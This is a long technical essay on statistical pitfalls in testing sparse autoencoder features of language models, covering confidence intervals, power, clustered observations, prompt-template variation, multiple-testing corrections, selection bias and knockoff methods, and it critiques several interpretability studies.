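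The many simulations of how correlation tests cope with non-normal data are of limited help here. According to *Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data*, earlier comparisons covered a wide range of unbounded distributions but none that are both skewed and bounded. SAE activation scores are skewed and bounded, since they pile up at zero and can't go below it. A researcher with the raw scores can run the permutation test alongside the t-test and report both.

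### Confidence intervals

A p-value addresses only a correlation of exactly zero. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of correlations that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, stretches the scale of $r$ so that its sampling distribution is closer to normal:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

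For r = 0.14 and n = 400, $z$ is 0.141 and its standard error is 0.050. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side and converting back to r gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.23. The condition explains 0.2% of the variance in scores at the lower end of this interval and 5.5% at the upper end. The equivalent range for Cohen's d is from about 0.09, a negligible effect, to 0.48, close to the benchmark for a medium effect.

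Fisher's formula assumes that both variables are normally distributed, which a two-valued condition can't be. *Differential co-expression network analysis with DCoNA reveals isomiR targeting aberrations*, a genetics paper that compares correlations between two groups of samples, notes that without normality the variance of the transformed value may depend on the true correlation. NCSS gives a large-sample formula that Robert Tate derived for the point-biserial correlation in 1954. Tate's formula gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.24, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. Neither formula accounts for the pairing of the scores or the small number of firings.

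As Greenland and colleagues point out, the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over many studies in which all the assumptions hold. It isn't the probability that the true correlation lies between 0.04 and 0.23.

### Reading the null results

He and colleagues also tested whether the feature's activation correlates with correct answers. Under chain of thought, correct answers had a mean score of 0.10 and wrong answers 0.12, with r = -0.02 and p = 0.80. Under the direct prompt, the means were 0.00 and 0.02, with r = -0.06 and p = 0.40. They conclude that the feature marks entry into a reasoning mode and doesn't reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad. They give this as the reason steering with the feature adds little when the prompt already asks for a chain of thought.

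A p-value of 0.80 means that the data would be unsurprising if the correlation were zero, but they would be just as unsurprising under many other values. With n = 200, the 95% interval runs from -0.16 to 0.12 for the chain-of-thought result and from -0.20 to 0.08 for the direct prompt. The data therefore don't rule out weak correlations in either direction, including some about as strong as the 0.14 that He and colleagues treat as a finding.

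For a sparse feature there is a further problem, which the interval alone doesn't reveal. Scores can't be negative, so the largest possible positive correlation with correctness occurs when every wrong answer scores zero. Writing $\bar{x}$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of all the chain-of-thought scores, and $p_c$ and $p_w$ for the shares of correct and wrong answers, that maximum is

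$$r_{\max} = \frac{\bar{x}}{s}\sqrt{\frac{p_w}{p_c}} = \frac{0.10}{0.41}\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{0.79}} \approx 0.13$$

This assumes that 79% of the 200 answers were correct, as on the full test set. With 200 scores, a correlation of 0.13 has a p-value of about 0.08, so the test would not have reached significance even if the feature had fired only on correct answers. The upper end of the interval, 0.12, is almost the strongest positive correlation that scores like these allow. The result does count against the feature firing mainly on wrong answers, because the correlation could then have reached about -0.47.

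The test under the direct prompt is weaker still. The published figures are consistent with a feature that fired on about two of the 200 direct answers, both of them wrong. The model gets 24.5% of the questions right under this template, so two random firings would both fall on wrong answers 57% of the time, and we can learn little about answer quality from this result.

The contrast between the tests is also less certain than their p-values of 0.006 and 0.80 suggest. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern argued in a 2006 paper that a significant result and a non-significant one often don't differ significantly. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) illustrates this with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which correspond to results 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the results come from independent experiments with equal standard errors, the difference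 between them is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.4, which is consistent with noise.

The right approach is to test the difference itself. On Fisher's scale, the correlations of 0.14 (n = 400) and -0.02 (n = 200) are 0.161 apart, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{397}+\frac{1}{197}} = 0.087$$

The difference is 1.85 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.065. This is approximate because both correlations include the chain-of-thought answers. The difference between 0.14 and the direct-prompt value of -0.06 is significant at the 0.05 level, with a p-value of about 0.02, but only because the signs are opposite. Whether the feature is more strongly related to the template than to correctness depends on the absolute values, 0.14 and 0.06, which are less than one standard error apart.

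The contrast looks larger partly because the test for the condition had twice as many scores. A correlation of 0.10 is significant with 400 scores (p = 0.046) but not with 200 (p = 0.16).

He and colleagues may still be right that the feature has nothing to do with answer quality. Their estimates are close to zero and don't suggest a positive relation. But these tests had almost no chance of detecting one, so the results are consistent with the "mode, not quality" hypothesis but provide little evidence for it.

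### When a feature stays silent

The same caution applies to individual prompts. A value of zero for a feature labelled "reasoning" only shows that the model isn't reasoning if the feature fires reliably whenever reasoning is present.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably features fire on text similar to the passages that activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it fires, had a language model write 10 new passages of the same kind, and recorded the share of new passages on which the feature fired, which they call its sensitivity. Their main analysis used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had 0.2 or lower. The passages that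 activate such a feature would suggest a clear meaning, but the feature fails to fire on at least half of the similar passages.

To check whether the new passages were really similar to the feature's own examples, the researchers showed people 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature. These were mixed with real activating passages and unrelated ones, and the judges weren't told which was which. They rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real ones "indistinguishable" from the feature's own examples, and called only one failed passage unrelated.

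One known cause of missed passages is absorption, where a general SAE feature such as "math" stays at zero because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires in its place. The concept is still present in the model's activations, but a test of one feature at a time would miss it.

Most features had high sensitivity, though. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, the same size as the SAE that contains feature 8629, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages probably overstate the sensitivity of SAE features in general, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing when a passage was shortened. Those exclusions removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

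Low sensitivity could explain why feature 8629 fires on so few chain-of-thought answers (between one in 18 and one in 9, by the earlier estimates). But Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity against the passages that activate a feature, not against a label chosen by a researcher. Feature 8629 could score highly on their test and still not fire on most worked solutions if it responds to something narrower than reasoning, such as a particular way of opening an answer. Running their procedure on the feature would help distinguish these explanations. If the feature fires on most new texts that resemble its strongest examples, the label "reasoning mode" is too broad.

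## Sample size and what counts as one observation

The test of feature 8629 against the prompting condition used 400 activation scores, and each test against answer correctness used 200. Whether that is enough depends on how small a correlation the researcher wants to detect and whether the 400 scores are independent observations.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when an effect of a stated size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% at the two-sided 5% level. On Fisher's scale, the observed correlation varies around the true one with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. It has to land 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true value must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. Setting artanh r equal to the sum of these distances and solving for n gives

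$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}}}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

with $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{\text{power}} = 0.84$.

| True r | Equivalent d (equal groups) | Scores needed, both conditions together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.08 | about 4,900 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 783 |
| 0.14 | 0.28 | 398 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 85 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 29 |

Detecting a correlation half as large requires roughly four times as many scores. A search over many features needs a significance threshold stricter than 5%, which raises every figure in the table.

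Power computed from an observed effect only restates the p-value (a result with p = 0.05 always has a computed power of about 50%). The 400 scores in the running case are close to the number needed to detect r = 0.14 reliably, but this doesn't show that the sample was large enough, because 0.14 is the observed result. A power calculation is useful when the researcher chooses the effect in advance, for instance the smallest one that would matter. The true correlation could be as low as 0.04, the bottom of the confidence interval, and detecting that reliably would take twelve times as many scores.

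The formula can also give the smallest effect that a test with a given sample size can reliably detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language model evaluations, recommends computing this before deciding whether to run a test. For the correctness tests, which have 200 scores each, the smallest reliably detectable correlation is 0.20, well above the ceiling of about 0.13 for a positive correlation under chain of thought.

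### Samples that are too large or too small

A large enough sample makes even a negligible correlation significant. Putting all of GSM8K's roughly 8,500 problems into both templates would give about 17,000 scores, and a correlation of about 0.015 would then be significant. Two prompts with different wording will almost always have at least slightly different effects on an active feature, so a significant result from a sample this large is nearly guaranteed, and readers learn very little from it.

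Small samples have the opposite fault. They miss most real effects, and the ones they do catch look too big, because only an overestimate can pass the threshold. Suppose the true correlation is 0.14:

| Scores | Smallest significant r | Power | Average r among significant positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.31 | 14% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 28% | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 51% | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.16 |

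If the true correlation is 0.14, every significant positive result from 40 scores is at least double the true value, while significant results from 400 scores exaggerate it only slightly. The exaggeration at 400 is greater if the true correlation is smaller. A true correlation of 0.05 would reach significance in only about 17% of samples of 400, and the significant positive results would average about 0.12, not far from the published figure.

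### Tokens, paraphrases and repeated answers

All these numbers assume independent scores. A researcher could get a larger n by reading the feature at every token, since 200 answers under each template contain about 50,000 tokens at the average lengths that He and colleagues report. But readings from the same answer are not independent, because they share a question, a template and most of the preceding text.

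Suppose each answer supplies m readings with variance σ², and any two readings from the same answer have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If m readings from one answer each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their mean has variance (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], compared with σ²/m for independent readings. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of readings by it gives the effective sample size. With 20 readings from each of 400 answers and an invented ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 8,000 readings carry as much information about the mean as about 1,194 independent ones. A test that treats all 8,000 as independent uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 2.6. Longer answers add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 400/0.3, or about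 1,333.

Miller measured the same problem in model evaluations. The MGSM benchmark consists of 250 grade-school maths questions, each in ten languages. Clustered standard errors, which allow for this grouping, were 1.88 times the ordinary ones. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 and means the 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones.

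A dispute over GSM8K is partly about what counts as one observation. The GSM-Symbolic study took 100 GSM8K questions, made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did worse on the variants. All 5,000 variants come from those 100 originals, and a model that does badly on one original will probably do badly on its variants too. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with an analysis that treats results from the same original question as related. Only 8 of the 20 changes in accuracy were significant.

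Generating several answers to the same prompt needs similar care. At step 1 the feature's activation depends only on the prompt, so ten runs give ten copies of one reading. Here ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10. A maximum over 20 steps can differ from run to run, and averaging the runs then removes some noise. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that depends on which question was drawn, Var(x), and a part that comes from the randomness of the answer, σ². If K answers per question are averaged into one score, the variance of the mean over n questions is

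$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\sigma^2/K}{n}$$

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Treating all the answers as separate observations would make the standard error wrong.

Taking a single answer per prompt is also risky when there are few items. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of one task, listing uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses to each. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. With one response per prompt, that noise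 could not be separated from an effect of the prompt. This is less of a problem in the running case, because each template's mean covers 200 answers.

The simplest safeguard is to reduce each prompt to one score before testing, as He and colleagues did. If a study includes paraphrases of each question, the question, not the paraphrase, counts as one observation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

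### The same question under both templates

A question that appears once in each template also gives two related scores, but here the relationship usually helps. The two scores belong to opposite conditions, so whatever raises both of them cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If c is the correlation between a question's two scores, their difference has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1-x_0) = s_1^2+s_0^2-2\,c\,s_1 s_0$$

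A paired t-test takes this difference for every question and divides the average by $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x_1-x_0)/n_q}$, where $n_q$ is the number of questions. The ordinary t-test treats c as zero. Pairing therefore makes the test more sensitive when the same questions tend to score high under both templates, makes no difference when c is zero, and makes the test slightly less sensitive when c is negative.

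If the two standard deviations are equal, a correlation of c reduces the variance by the fraction c, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example for this case reduces the variance by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12. The 969 questions he then calculates for detecting a three-point difference should therefore be about 727.) The gain is smaller for feature 8629 because its standard deviations, 0.41 and 0.13, are so unequal. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by only 29%.

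He and colleagues used the ordinary test and published no per-question values, so c is unknown and readers can't run the paired test. The published means and standard deviations still limit how much the result could change. Even a perfect correlation would only reduce the standard error from 0.030 to 0.020. In the other direction, activation scores can't be negative, so the average product of a question's two scores can't be either. The covariance is that average minus the product of the two means, so it is at least −0.10 × 0.01 = −0.001, and c is at least −0.02. Pairing would therefore increase the standard error by at most about half a percent, so the paired test couldn't have given a much weaker result.

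The sign-flip test, the permutation version, randomly flips the sign of each question's difference, which has the same effect as the earlier swapping of labels within questions. A question that scores zero under both templates has a difference of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. If feature 8629 fired on 11 chain-of-thought answers and 1 direct answer, as in the earlier reconstruction, at most 12 of the 200 questions affect the test. If the question with the direct firing also fires equally strongly under chain of thought, its difference is zero and the remaining ten differences all have the same sign. The p-value is then 0.002 instead of 0.006.

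Planning a paired study requires counting questions instead of scores:

$$n_q = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(x_1-x_0)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference in means to be detected. With δ = 0.09 and c = 0, feature 8629 needs 179 questions, or 358 scores. The correlation formula gives 366 scores for the equivalent r of 0.146. A reader who mistakes one kind of n for the other will be wrong by a factor of two.

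### One template per condition

Two hundred questions are a reasonable sample of grade-school word problems. But there is only one chain-of-thought template and one direct template, each a sample of one from the many ways to ask for reasoning or for a bare answer. Adding questions makes the estimated difference between these two prompts more precise but gives no information about other prompts.

Psychologists have faced this problem too. Experimenters would show many people a few words of two kinds, find a reliable difference, and generalise it to all words of those kinds. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. As Długosz and colleagues summarise it, researchers who ignore differences between individual words or sentences can mistake an accident of the chosen materials for a fact about language. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on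 the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that tests that allow for variation among people but not words, or the reverse, can in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides summarise one reply to Clark, which is that researchers rarely draw their materials at random, and that matching items across conditions or rotating them through both removes most of the bias. This defence works for the questions in the running case, since every question appears in both conditions. It doesn't work for the templates, because a chain-of-thought template defines its condition and so can't be used in the direct condition.

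A mixed model makes the consequence explicit. It combines fixed effects, which the researcher wants to estimate for their own sake, with random effects, which stand for a sample from a larger population. For condition c (1 for chain of thought, 0 for direct), template j and item i, write

$$x_{cji} = \mu + \beta c + u_{cj} + v_i + e_{cji}$$

Here β is the effect of asking for reasoning, $u_{cj}$ is the peculiarity of one template, $v_i$ that of one item, and $e_{cji}$ everything else. With J templates per condition and I items, each item in every template, the estimate of β has a standard error of

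$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{J}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{IJ}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between templates within a condition. The item effects cancel because both conditions use the same items, which is the benefit of pairing again. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that a model of this type, with questions as random effects, reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas when there are two models to compare. Adding templates as a second random effect extends the idea. A fuller model would also let questions respond differently to the two conditions, but that contribution shrinks as questions are added. The template term doesn't, so with unlimited questions the standard error still can't fall below

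$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{J}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma_T$ is 0.05. The floor on the standard error is then about 0.07 with one template per condition and 0.022 with ten. With one template, adding the sampling error of 0.030 from the questions gives a total standard error of 0.077. The observed difference of 0.09 then has a 95% interval for β from −0.06 to 0.24. The p-value of 0.006 would still be correct for these two prompts, but the data would be compatible with no general effect of asking for reasoning.

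A template standard deviation of 0.05 is half the mean of 0.10, but it accounts for only 1.5% of the variance among the chain-of-thought scores. Averaging over 200 questions shrinks the other 98.5% but not the template's share. Even a $\sigma_T$ of 0.024 would be enough to make the difference non-significant. The model probably overstates template variation in the direct condition, where the mean is 0.01 and templates have little room to differ. If only the chain-of-thought templates varied, the floor for one template would be 0.05 instead of 0.07.

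With one template per condition, $\sigma_T$ can't be estimated. Any difference between the two means could come from β or from the two values of u, and adding more questions won't separate them.

### How much templates vary in practice

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same reasoning to evaluations, treating both items and prompt variants as random effects. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contain the true value less often as items are added, because they narrow around the result from one arbitrary set-up. In two applications, on safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

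Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the safety ratings, while the choice of model that did the rating accounted for 44%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In a study by Haase and colleagues, ten prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Five of the ten were deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, so the 36% overstates the effect of rewording alone.

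These studies measured outputs. The closest evidence on the inside of a model comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), which tested the stability of circuits, sets of connections that appear to carry out a task. For circuits found in repeated runs, it measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.56 when the input examples were resampled and 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased, so the choice of examples mattered more than the wording. This gives some support to the usual practice of varying the questions first. But the models were small, the tasks were short and rule-like, and a circuit is different from a single sparse feature. None of these studies provides a value of $\sigma_T$ for feature 8629.

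He and colleagues also tried three other prompts that encourage careful work. All three activated the feature more than the direct prompt did, and some activated it more than the step-by-step prompt did. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one chain-of-thought template. But the comparison still has only one direct template. If the five templates were interchangeable, the direct one would rank lowest one time in five by chance.

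### Designing for templates

The number of templates limits how small the p-value can be when a researcher shuffles condition labels among whole templates. With three templates per condition, only 20 arrangements exist, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10. The minimum is about 0.03 with four per condition and about 0.008 with five.

The study could use more templates while still collecting 400 answers by splitting the 200 questions into ten blocks of 20, with a different pair of templates for each block. With $\sigma_T$ at 0.05, the standard error would fall from 0.077 to 0.038. A difference of 0.09 would then give a t-statistic of 2.4, above the 2.26 that a t-test on the ten block differences requires for significance.

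The templates can also be matched. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) includes a set of GSM8K prompts with the same task instructions and answer format that differ only in the phrase asking for reasoning. If each combination of instructions and format appears once with a request for reasoning and once with a request for a direct answer, its effect cancels, just as a question's does. Only the variation between the requests then remains in $\sigma_T$.

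Messing cautions against treating direct and chain-of-thought prompts as variants of one prompt, because switching between them can change what is being measured. In the model above, the condition is therefore a fixed effect, and only the wordings within each condition are random.

Treating templates as random can make a real effect harder to detect. Forster and Dickinson found that tests allowing for variation in both people and items are very conservative when items vary little, and using few templates leaves few degrees of freedom. If the claim concerns only two particular prompts, for example because a product uses exactly those, treating the templates as fixed is the right choice and the ordinary paired test applies. ExecutiveGov describes a similar distinction in 2026 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy across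 a broader population of similar questions, which need separate calculations. The claim that feature 8629 marks a "reasoning mode" is about a broader population of prompts, but the published p-value covers only the two that were tested.

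## Searching thousands of features for one that differs

The sample sizes above apply when a researcher chooses a feature before testing it. He et al. instead found feature 8629 by ranking the SAE's features by how much they differed between templates and keeping the top ones. Such a search produces sizeable correlations even when no feature responds to the template, and an ordinary p-value isn't corrected for the search.

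### What chance produces in a large dictionary

The SAE in the running case has 65,536 features. If none of them responded to the template, testing each at the 5% level would still give about 65,536 × 0.05 = 3,277 significant results. About 393 features would have a p-value of 0.006 or lower, the value published for feature 8629.

We can also estimate how strong the best of these chance correlations will be. If the features are independent, the probability that at least one of $m$ has a p-value below $p$ is

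$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With m = 65,536, this reaches one half when p is about 0.00001, or 4.4 standard errors from zero. A correlation from 400 scores has a standard error of about 0.05, so the strongest correlation in a typical search through pure noise is about 0.22. An r of 0.14 is reasonable evidence of a difference for a feature named in advance, but it is weaker than the best result that noise usually produces in a search through 65,536 features.

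These figures assume that every feature's correlation varies roughly normally, which is too pessimistic for sparse features. In a permutation test on 400 scores, a feature with fewer than six nonzero scores cannot get a p-value below 0.05, even if those scores all come from the same condition. If each prompt is scored at its last token, and 91 features are active there on average, as on ordinary text, the 400 prompts give 36,400 nonzero scores, enough for at most about 6,070 features to have six each. The expected number of false positives is then at most about 300, instead of 3,277. Researchers can drop features with fewer than six nonzero scores before correcting for multiple tests, as long as they count the scores without looking at which template each came from.

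### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, $m$. At a 5% level, each null feature then has a $0.05/m$ chance of passing. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of these chances, so it is at most 5%, however the features depend on one another.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the features declared to differ. It works as follows:

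1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a threshold of $kq/m$, where $q$ is the chosen false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that feature and every feature ranked above it.

Here are ten invented p-values, with both error rates set at 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
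|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Six features pass without a correction, two with Bonferroni, and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the last p-value in the ranked list that meets its threshold, here rank 5, and keeps every feature up to that rank. The feature at rank 4 therefore passes even though its p-value misses its own threshold.

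The thresholds come from estimating the share of false positives among the features that pass. Accepting every p-value up to $t$ produces at most $mt$ false positives on average. If $k$ features pass, the estimated share is $mt/k$, and requiring this to be at most $q$ gives $t \le kq/m$.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. SAE features can also depend negatively on one another, for example when a specific feature fires in place of a general one. A version that is safe under any dependence divides the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 12 for 65,536 features. The ordinary version often works well despite mild violations, but its performance is worth checking on shuffled labels.

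A p-value of 0.006 is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for even ten tests. With 65,536 tests, the threshold is 0.00000076, and a correlation from 400 scores has to reach about 0.24 to be significant. To meet that threshold under the permutation test, a feature would need at least 21 nonzero scores, all from one condition. The reconstruction of feature 8629 has only 12, so its p-value could not fall below 0.0004 even if all 12 came from chain-of-thought answers.

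Feature 8629 might well pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, though. At a 5% false discovery rate, a p-value of 0.006 qualifies if at least 7,864 features have p-values that low, which is 20 times the 393 expected by chance. The two templates differ in dozens of words, so thousands of features may really differ between them. In that case feature 8629 probably differs too, but no correction for multiple testing can show whether the difference concerns reasoning or wording.

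### The cost in prompts

The power formula from the previous section also works with a corrected threshold. For 80% power, the scores needed are roughly:

| True r | One feature named in advance | Shortlist of 10, Bonferroni | All 65,536 features, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 783 | 1,325 | 3,330 |
| 0.14 | 398 | 673 | 1,690 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 142 | 353 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 47 | 114 |

Testing 65,536 features instead of one requires only about four times as many scores, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off quickly. Running a few thousand more prompts through a model takes little effort compared with recruiting patients or scanning brains, so there is little excuse for reporting an uncorrected search. A very sparse feature may need more scores than the table gives, because it also has to fire often enough.

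Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when many features fire on the same prompts. A permutation test of the whole search avoids this by accounting for the overlap between features. The researcher randomly swaps or keeps the two labels within each question, recomputes the correlation for every feature, and records the largest absolute value. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large the strongest correlation tends to be by chance for these prompts and features. A feature passes if its correlation with the original labels, in absolute value, exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

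### Selecting and testing on the same data

If a researcher picks the best of 65,536 features and reports its r from the same prompts used to pick it, the estimate is biased. In the all-noise example, the selected feature has an r of about 0.22 and a nominal p-value of about 0.00001, but its expected correlation on 400 new scores is zero.

The bias also affects real features. Suppose one feature has a true correlation of 0.14 and all the others are noise. With 400 scores, the largest chance correlation is around 0.22, and the real feature exceeds it in only about 5% of searches, so its observed correlation in those searches is well above the true value. With 2,000 scores, the largest chance correlation is only about 0.10, and the real feature ranks first about 96% of the time, with much less exaggeration.

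The remedy is to test the chosen feature on prompts that were not used to choose it. If the researcher fixes the feature, the layer, the activation score and the number of prompts before looking at the new data, the ordinary p-value is valid without correction for the search. If the researcher tests ten candidates on the new prompts, they need to correct only for those ten tests.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, followed this design in a study of four models and eleven tasks. They used 7,063 prompts to decide which features were active, run the tests and choose the candidates, applying Benjamini-Hochberg separately within each task. They then estimated what the chosen features do using only another 1,755 prompts. The separation wasn't perfect because they also used this second group to set the size of some interventions, and they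 label those comparisons as descriptive. They also mark which analyses they specified only after seeing aggregate results.

In the running example, the search used 1,000 questions from the GSM8K training set, which gives 2,000 scores. The correlation of 0.14 came from "200 GSM8K samples". He and colleagues don't say which split these came from, but they write elsewhere that all reported evaluation results use the test set, so the 200 questions were probably not part of the search. If so, the p-value of 0.006 needs no correction for the search through the dictionary. They also report two other tests alongside this one, for answer correctness, but 0.006 is still below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three tests.

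If the 200 questions were among the 1,000 used for the search, the result would be much weaker evidence. A feature that won the search by chance, with a correlation of 0.10 over 2,000 scores, would also average about 0.10 over any random 400 of them, which is most of the published 0.14. The search used the score at the first step, while the test used the maximum over 20 steps. This difference would weaken the carry-over but not remove it, because the 20 steps include the first. Stating which split the 200 questions came from would resolve the question.

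### Knockoffs

Another way to find out how many discoveries chance would produce is to add artificial features that can't carry any signal and count how many are selected. Enkhbayar (2025) applied one such method, Model-X knockoffs, to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*

Each real feature gets an artificial partner, its knockoff. The set of knockoffs has the same correlations among its members as the real features have, and a knockoff correlates with the other real features just as its original does. But the procedure generates the knockoffs without looking at the labels. For a table X of activation scores, with one row per text and each feature's mean subtracted, Enkhbayar computed the knockoffs as

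$$\tilde{X} = X\,(I-\Sigma^{-1}S) + U L^{\top}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and $I$ is the identity matrix. $S$ is a diagonal matrix that sets how far the knockoffs may depart from their originals, and $U$ is random noise from a normal distribution. $L$ transforms the noise so that the knockoffs have the required covariances. Each knockoff is therefore a weighted mixture of the real features plus noise.

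The next step is to predict the labels from the real features and the knockoffs together, using a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. Each feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

the size of its own coefficient minus that of its knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the smallest cut-off $t$ for which

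$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le q$$

and keeps the features with $W_j \ge t$.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many to estimate Σ from so few sentences, so the analysis covered only the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features, with a cut-off of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

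The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so any one set of discoveries can have a higher share of false ones. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, which is too strong. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps to predict the label when the other 511 are available, so a feature that duplicates another can fail the test even though it correlates strongly with sentiment. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that the 75% of features that weren't selected carry no relevant signal.

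As further support, the paper reports that the $W$ scores of selected and rejected features differ by a Cohen's d of 1.79. But the features were selected by $W$, so this is another case of selecting and testing on the same data, and a large gap was inevitable. Separating the top quarter of a list of normally distributed random numbers from the rest gives a d of about 2.7 by the same formula. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on its training data, and the paper reports no result on new sentences.

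The bigger concern is whether the knockoffs meet the guarantee's requirement that swapping any feature with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar's knockoffs match means and covariances, which is sufficient if the features are normally distributed. But SAE features are zero on most text and never negative. Two of the ten highest-ranked features fire on only 5% and 7% of the sentences. A knockoff made with normal noise takes both positive and negative values and is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell apart from the real feature.

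It is unclear how much this matters. With thousands of sentences, the coefficient of a feature that is unrelated to everything behaves much like that of a normal variable with the same variance, so the method may work approximately. It is less likely to work for features whose firing patterns are related, such as one that fires only when another is silent, because a covariance captures little of that relationship. The paper's introduction claims control of the false discovery rate without any assumption of normality, but its abstract mentions the "Gaussian surrogate", which is the more accurate description. The published result comes from a single random seed. A useful check would be to make artificial labels from a few known features, run the method many times with fresh knockoffs, and count how many selected features are false.

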